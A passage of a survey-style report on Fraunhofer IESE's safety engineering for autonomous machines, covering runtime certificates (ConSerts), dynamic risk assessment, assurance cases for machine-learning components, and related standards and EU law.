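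The guide's main example is a robot arm that takes parts out of boxes on a workbench while a person brings and removes the boxes. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology provided the use case. A laser scanner watches the floor around the bench. The robot's demand is a length of time during which nobody can reach it, and this has to be at least as long as the arm needs to stop. The scanner's guarantee follows from the size of its empty zone:

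t = (S − S_min) / 1.6 m/s

S is the depth of the zone, 1.6 m/s is the assumed speed of a person, and S_min is the distance needed to allow for the scanner's delay and measuring errors. A zone 1.6 metres deeper than S_min therefore gives the robot one second. A shallower zone gives it less time, so the arm has to move more slowly. A health and safety engineer still has to approve the installation by hand, and the ConSert includes this approval as another condition.

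Each monitor has about 150 fixed lines of code and about ten more for each element of the ConSert, so a monitor with 30 elements has roughly 450 lines, few enough for a reviewer to read. The developers also measured computing time and program size on a small board with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kB of working memory, comparable to the chips in safety-critical devices. These measurements don't show whether the guarantees were correct or whether the robot got more work done. In 2022 the developers could not yet validate the step that compiles the Rust code into a running program, and they warn that the risk analysis for the robot may be incomplete or wrong.

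### Digital Dependability Identities

A ConSert contains the conditions for a guarantee. The reasons for believing the guarantee are in the component's Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a machine-readable package that links its hazard analysis, fault trees, requirements and assurance argument. The buyer of a part combines its DDI with others into one for the whole system. If the supplier later changes a sensor, software can help trace which safety claims depended on the old one. This matters because, according to Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, a company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of one powertrain controller in a year.

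Companies are unlikely to agree on one tool, so the DDI uses a common exchange format, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. Each company translates its existing models into this format and can hide confidential details. For use in the field, engineers reduce the full DDI to a runtime DDI, which holds little more than the ConSerts and the rules for monitoring their conditions.

IESE developed the format and its tools in the EU project DEIS with the universities of Hull and York, the engineering firm AVL and others. In a railway case from that project, software used DDIs to check safety requirements automatically against component fault trees. The German project CrESt dealt with collaborating embedded systems more generally and produced the study of uncertainty by Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues that discusses a speed-limit sign in New York. SESAME, an EU project on teams of robots,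 continued the unfinished work on DDIs. The 2015 paper had called ConSerts an "embryonic" DDI, and in 2022 Fraunhofer IESE still described the full integration of ConSerts as ongoing work in SESAME.

### Why worst-case assumptions make vehicles slow

ConSerts describe what a machine can currently do, but not how dangerous its surroundings are. Engineers usually account for that danger in advance by assuming the worst, for example that the car ahead might brake with full force at any moment or that any pedestrian might step into the road. A vehicle that always allows for this is safe but slow. In Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), Rasmus Adler, who manages IESE's research programme on autonomous systems, says that such calculations also have trouble with several risks at once, such as a pedestrian on the left and a cyclist on the right. The article also mentions pilot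 studies by German car makers in which passengers found autonomous vehicles mostly slow and hesitant.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) criticise RSS on similar grounds. Human drivers often break its distance rules in normal traffic, so a car that keeps to them may react with overcautious manoeuvres, which could even reduce safety. They propose keeping such rules but adjusting their parameters to the situation, an approach called dynamic risk management. The machine monitors its own abilities, for example with ConSerts, and separately estimates the risk around it. It then chooses the fastest behaviour that is still safe.

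For the risk estimate, Jan Reich and Mario Trapp proposed *SINADRA* (2020), short for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment. An open-source version followed in 2021. Intel's part went beyond RSS here, because two of the five people who wrote the paper on it, Fabian Oboril and Kay-Ulrich Scholl, worked at Intel. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, describe four steps:

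1. The software recognises the type of situation, for example following another car.
2. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability at each link, estimates what the other road users intend to do.
3. From these intentions the software generates a range of possible paths, each with a probability.
4. It compares the paths with the car's own plan and rates the risk.

The second step is the main difference from methods that only track movement. A car that measures the speed of the vehicle ahead detects braking once it has begun, but a cause of braking may be visible earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver ahead brakes hard with a probability of 30% if a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing and 1% if not. If the camera gives a 90% probability that a pedestrian is waiting, the probability of hard braking is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 27%. Where the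 probability of a pedestrian is only 1%, the probability of hard braking is about 1.3%. A worst-case design would keep the same distance in both places.

If the result shows that the driving software is planning something too risky, the safety supervisor can, for instance, lower the speed limit or increase the minimum gap. It can also use the output of an uncertainty wrapper. If the camera's error bound rises in fog, the supervisor treats the car's perception as weaker and the situation as riskier.

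Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk that a car in front would brake. This showed that the steps work together, but not how accurate the estimates are. *ReSonAte* (2021), which describes a comparable method from another group, also used CARLA, but compared the estimated likelihood of a collision with the collisions that occurred and found a strong correlation.

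### LOPAAS

IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York combined their work in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems). The project began in 2021 with €3 million over three years from an internal Fraunhofer programme, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonome Systeme erfordern Paradigmenwechsel im Safety Engineering* (2021). IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on AI-based situation recognition and monitoring its uncertainty, and York worked on the safety argument. The partners studied robotaxis and motorway pilots, which take over driving on well-mapped motorways in simple weather.

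Schneider, Reich and colleagues explain the principle behind the name. The outermost layer is the learned component, which engineers can make somewhat easier to understand but cannot fully verify. Supervisors come next and check its results, and some of them may use AI themselves. The last layer is simple, conventional software that engineers can assure with established methods, and it is responsible for safety. Ideally, the other layers work so well that this software hardly ever has to act.

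When the project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported a reference safety architecture and contributions to several standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. Adler said vehicles could now make decisions close to how people react. The announcement contains no measurements to support this, so the architecture and the work on standards are the firmer results.

### Warehouse robots and a shuttle bus

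Dynamic risk management has come closest to commercial use in warehouses. Hitachi worked with IESE on mobile robots that share aisles with people. Such robots usually brake as if anyone nearby might walk into their path. The new design uses the person's current task or earlier movements at the same spot to estimate how likely that is. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), by IESE and Hitachi staff, describes the method, which combines ConSerts and SINADRA.

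The partners evaluated the concept in a simulation, and Fraunhofer IESE predicts that it would cut the robots' movement time by 20% when people and robots move in similar directions. There is no comparable figure for robots and people who cross paths or meet head-on. In 2023 Adler said that the approach worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. Neither partner has published accident or productivity figures from a working warehouse.

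There is less to report outside warehouses. The robotics laboratory RRLab in Kaiserslautern and IESE combined their risk models for vehicles in pedestrian zones. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* names simulation and an autonomous shuttle bus as test platforms but gives no results. The robot at the workbench was a demonstrator. IESE has used the tractor and baler as a worked example of ConSerts since at least 2015, but no field trial has been published.

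### Who vouches for the risk model?

An expert checks a ConSert before delivery. Its logic is short, and each condition is either true or false. The probabilities in a Bayesian network are harder to verify because they come from experts or data, and a reviewer who reads the program will not notice that 1% should have been 3%.

In the truck example, Reich, Schneider and colleagues require a monitor that replaces a worst-case assumption to meet the integrity level that the hazard demands, which for the trucks is ASIL D, the highest level in the car industry. Writing four years later, Schneider, Reich and colleagues think that ConSerts can reach a high level without much trouble, but that parts of the risk assessment may not. They also call it an open question whether effective safety measures exist for AI-based models. They therefore rely on the conventional last layer, which has to keep the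 vehicle safe even if the risk model is wrong.

That answer limits the benefit of the risk model. If the last layer is still designed for the worst case, it will intervene as early as before. If it is designed for less, someone has to show that the worst case is rare enough, and safety then depends on the risk model after all. The outer layers can still avoid some interventions, for example by slowing the vehicle gently before a crossing. This makes the ride smoother but doesn't by itself justify a smaller gap between two trucks.

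Unforeseen situations are a problem for both methods. If the engineers forgot that a truck's brakes can overheat on a long descent, the guarantee may be false even when every condition in the ConSert is true. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that no known approach can claim to find all hazards, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) concludes that manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles diligently in the field. ConSerts cover only variants that engineers have foreseen, so Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety for Autonomous Systems* overstates what they can do when it presents dynamic risk management as a way to behave dependably even in situations that the developers did not consider. A risk model may generalise somewhat further, but Schneider, Reich and colleagues list identifying the relevant risk factors as an unsolved problem.

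In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler (2020) wrote that it was still unclear how to certify that a system will always understand its situation well enough. The 2024 overview by Schneider, Reich and colleagues still finds that safety standards give too little guidance for automated machines that cooperate. IESE responds by building dynamic risk management on its runtime certificates, called ConSerts, so that experts approve the possible guarantees beforehand and the machine only selects among them. This is a good argument for ConSerts, because an authority could inspect every permitted outcome before the machine is sold. The argument is weaker for SINADRA, whose risk estimates vary with the situation, and IESE has not named an authority that has approved a product based on such an estimate.

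## How does IESE argue that an AI system is safe, and who uses its work?

An authority that approves a machine has to judge whether its fault trees, error bounds and runtime checks together make the risk acceptable. IESE's researchers want manufacturers to set out this reasoning in an assurance case. Under functional-safety standards, manufacturers usually don't have to do this, because the engineer determines a safety integrity level (SIL), the general industrial counterpart of the car industry's ASIL, and picks measures for that level from a table.

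*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Kläs, 2022) explains why a similar table for machine learning would be hard to write. The standards never state how effective the measures for ordinary software have to be, so nobody can check whether a new measure for neural networks is equally good. Learned classifiers also commonly get between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong, while a safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level, may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Kläs conclude that the manufacturer has to argue for each system that the chosen measures are enough.

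### From the top claim to the evidence

The argument they propose starts before the neural network. The manufacturer first shows that ordinary software could hardly do the job, and that safeguards such as plausibility checks limit the consequences of a wrong output. Only then comes the claim that the learned model is sufficiently safe, which rests on two others:

- The probability of each critical failure is as low as reasonably practicable. The evidence comes from specifying, building, analysing and operating the model, for example a record showing that further training images brought little improvement.
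- The remaining probability is below a target number. Here the evidence comes from specification, testing and operation.

Both claims also need an argument about the data used in each phase. The first claim prevents a team from stopping at a lenient target when it could easily improve the system. The second is necessary because a team can do its best and still build something too dangerous.

The target number also addresses a weakness that IESE's researchers found in AMLAS, a popular method for building such arguments. Adler and staff of two German federal agencies describe the problem in a discussion paper, *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). An engineer using AMLAS may split "sufficiently safe" into "sufficiently good training data" and "a sufficiently correct model". But how good the data must be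 depends on how correct the model is, so a reviewer cannot check the two separately.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work out the second claim for a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The dangerous failure occurs when the component reports no stop sign where there is one and doesn't warn that it may be wrong. In their example, this may happen for at most 0.2% of stop signs, at a confidence level of 99.99%. They assume that such a target already exists. It could come from the expectation that automated cars crash less often than human drivers, but deriving it is a separate and difficult task.

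The safety argument starts with testing. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, a 0.2% miss rate would be 200 misses, but the component passes only with 148 or fewer, because its miss rate in the test could by chance be lower than its true rate.

The car may also leave the conditions of the test, for instance by crossing into France. As in the uncertainty wrapper, the researchers assume that the model is always wrong there. If p is the upper bound from the test and q the probability of being out of scope, the target becomes

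p(1 − q) + q ≤ 0.002.

With q at 0.0005, p can be at most about 0.0015, and the permitted number of misses falls from 148 to about 106. Fleet data help to estimate q, but the estimate usually also relies on expert judgement. As signs and streets change, q grows. Once it exceeds 0.002, no test result can meet the target, so the argument eventually stops holding unless someone updates the model.

Warnings during operation can make up for a weaker model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network misses 0.5% of stop signs and an uncertainty wrapper flags 70% of those misses. The unflagged misses are then 0.15% of all stop signs, which just meets the target if one ignores the statistical margin. However, the car drives more slowly because it has to react to every warning, including the false ones.

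Kläs and colleagues also consider errors in the labels of the test images. If labellers overlook dirty or half-hidden stop signs, these signs never enter the test set, which makes the test too easy.

Much of this evidence comes from data scientists, who seldom know safety engineers' tools. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) proposes a framework in Python and Jupyter Notebook, tools data scientists use every day, and demonstrates it on test data quality.

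Every step also rests on assumptions. An infrared camera, for example, can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. Adler and Kläs want manufacturers to check after delivery whether such assumptions still hold, using measurements called safety performance indicators. They take this idea from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

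### The ExamAI workshop

Adler and Kläs presented the proposal at a workshop of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, commissions for work safety and standardisation, and international working groups on AI safety. They mainly discussed factory machinery.

The participants had doubts about auditing. Ideally, two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same assurance case, but existing frameworks regulate how auditors proceed without specifying when a case is good enough. Calculating a confidence score for the whole argument doesn't solve this. Adler and Kläs cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on such scores when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

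Trade secrets are another obstacle. The supplier, manufacturer and operator all have to contribute to one continuous safety argument, and if a supplier keeps its part secret, the people best able to find a mistake in it can't see it. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than building such an argument. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science.

ExamAI recommended that politicians create experimental spaces where companies can try out assurance cases, support organisations that cannot afford to work on standards, and promote a change of culture in which safety engineers move away from checklists and AI developers adopt stricter engineering. In an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs added that regulators should prescribe only the claims at the top of an assurance case, because more detailed rules may require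 something that a particular safety argument doesn't need.

Three years later, Wolny and colleagues reported that nobody had yet published a detailed safety case for AI in machinery, although one of ExamAI's main recommendations had been to use safety cases there.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Nancy Leveson of MIT objected that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She argued that analysts should look for ways the system could be unsafe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still cites her paper.

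One reply is to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail, inside the assurance case. Rushby, who proposed runtime certification in 2008, and Robin Bloomfield made this part of a method called Assurance 2.0. The engineer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt openly. For the stop-sign component, the entries could look like this (the defeaters are invented):

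| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses few signs within its scope | Test with 100,000 images | Nobody filmed in snow |
| The car is rarely out of scope | Fleet positions, expert estimate | A new sign design is due next year |
| The wrapper flags most misses | Calibration data | Real fog differs from artificial fog |
| The labels are correct | A second person checks a sample | Both people overlook the same hidden signs |

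This makes one-sidedness easier to see, but the list contains only doubts that someone had and was willing to write down. The list works better if someone with no stake in the product writes it.

Wolny and colleagues similarly plan to publish an example safety case for an autonomous machine and invite anyone to collect counterarguments and replies. They concede, quoting earlier research, that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak", but respond that this is true of many methods in dependability engineering because experiments are laborious and expensive. Until there is stronger evidence, the reason to use assurance cases is that a reviewer can challenge an explicit argument more easily than an implicit one.

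### Simulation and faster updates

Some tests are too dangerous or too expensive to run on a road. Fraunhofer IESE's *Automotive & Commercial Vehicles* offers co-simulation with FERAL, the institute's framework for connecting separate simulators. In a co-simulation, the simulators advance in small time steps and exchange values, so the braking software reacts to a simulated radar and the simulated car then slows down. Engineers can start with a model of the software and later replace it with the real program or a virtual control unit. They could switch off the simulated radar at 100 km/h and record whether the car still stops. The recording supports a claim about the braking software, but the assurance case also needs a claim, with its own evidence, that the simulated brakes behave like real ones.

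Two new projects are meant to keep such evidence up to date when manufacturers change a car's software after sale. The EU-funded AI4SDV runs from September 2026 to October 2029, according to HLRS's *AI4SDV*. More than 50 partners want to use AI to write code, generate tests and find errors in designs. According to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), the goals are for AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term and for the first complete versions of functions to contain over 30% fewer errors. There are no results yet.

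IESE's task in AI4SDV is to study how AI can extract safety requirements from standards, help analyse changes and link safety cases across documents. Jan Reich, who heads IESE's Safety Engineering department, sees little point in faster software if the safety case "lags behind by months". The project is also examining how engineers can check and correct what the AI produces. These checks will be needed because an AI system that misreads a requirement could make the same mistake in the code and in the argument that the code is safe.

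*Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (idw, 2026) announced the Mod2SDV project on 2 December without giving numerical targets. IESE is scientific co-lead of the work on processes and safety verification. Its models link hazards, safety concepts and evidence to the parts of the vehicle. If an update changes how the car calculates its speed, software should follow these links and mark only the affected evidence as out of date. Engineers would then run only the missing tests, partly on virtual test benches that connect real components to simulations at several sites.

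The savings depend on complete links, because the software cannot find a dependency that nobody entered. They are also likely to be smaller for neural networks, because engineers can often confine a change in ordinary code to one function, but retraining a network can change its output for any image. The old test results therefore no longer count as evidence for the new version.

### Standards and the projects behind them

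Only some AI standards include assurance cases. The table's information on the contents of the technical documents comes from Wolny and colleagues.

| Document | Contents | IESE's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule | Autonomous systems in all industries; assurance cases are a core concept | The LOPAAS partners, including IESE, report submitting findings |
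| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles; the safety case is the key deliverable | Same report, repeated when LOPAAS ended |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor TS 22440 | AI and functional safety; no safety cases | The LOPAAS partners report submitting findings to TR 5469 |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Uncertainty in machine learning and how to quantify it | None named |
| German AI Standardization Roadmap | Overview and recommendations, with no requirements for products | None named |

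The evidence for IESE's contributions comes from the institute itself. Its article for KAN and its LOPAAS announcement name standards but no clause that IESE staff wrote. Submitting findings also doesn't mean that the standards adopted them. Adler and Kläs noted in 2022 that TR 5469 was moving towards fixed rules, the approach they were arguing against, and three years later neither it nor its successor included safety cases. They cite the roadmap for its difficulty in defining AI and don't mention helping to write it.

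ISO/PAS 8800 draws heavily on another project, KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"), in which the German car industry developed a safety argument for recognising pedestrians. The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million. IESE was not a partner. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* lists two Fraunhofer institutes, IKS and IAIS, which was the scientific coordinator. IKS worked on the assurance strategy, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*.

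The successor, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with €34.5 million. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* reports that IKS co-leads the formal part of the safety argument. The partner list names only the parent organisation, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, so it doesn't show whether IESE has a role. In the German car industry's largest joint efforts on this subject, the documented Fraunhofer work on safety arguments is therefore by IKS.

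### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

European product law sets general safety goals and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows such a standard can presume that its product complies with the law. In 2022, Adler and Kläs saw two problems with this approach. The standards for machinery assumed conventionally programmed software, which could keep useful AI safety functions off the market, and the draft AI Act did not mention assurance cases. They suggested that the law could specify the first steps of the safety argument.

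Wolny and colleagues returned to the subject after the EU had passed both the AI Act and a new Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Adler's co-authors came from the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the Federal Network Agency. The paper shows how the two laws interact for a camera system that uses AI to detect people near a machine. Under the AI Act, such a system is high-risk if it is a safety component and also needs an assessment by an independent body. If the system continues to learn after sale, the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment. If it doesn't, the assessment may still be necessary as long as no harmonised standard exists for the product, so a new standard could take the same camera out of the high-risk category.

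Their main criticism is that neither law contains an argument for why meeting its requirements makes a machine safe. They recommend safety cases to provide this argument, but warn that an independent assessor may reject a safety case even if it follows the available guidance.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, has since amended both laws and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The camera still qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injuries, but software that only plans a robot's fastest route may not.

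The Omnibus partly addresses the complaint about overlapping rules. The Commission has to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. By 2 August 2027 it must also specify where AI Act duties can be limited because a product law protects people at least as well. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B of its first annex. A machine builder therefore has to check the amended annex and Machinery Regulation before relying on the 2025 analysis.

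The criticism about the missing argument still applies to the AI Act's rules on technical documentation. As amended, the rules require the provider to demonstrate compliance with the Act's requirements. A safety case would also have to explain why compliance is enough.

### Who uses the methods

Adler and Kläs report from their own projects that the car industry already uses assurance cases heavily. This is evidence that the industry uses the general technique, which is older than IESE's work on AI, but not that it uses their two-part argument. In machinery manufacturing, safety cases are still rare, according to Wolny and colleagues.

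IESE's methods reach companies through training, software such as safeTbox, and joint projects like those with IAV and Hitachi. A company has adopted a method only when it sells a product whose safety depends on that method. The published accounts of these joint projects mention no such product.
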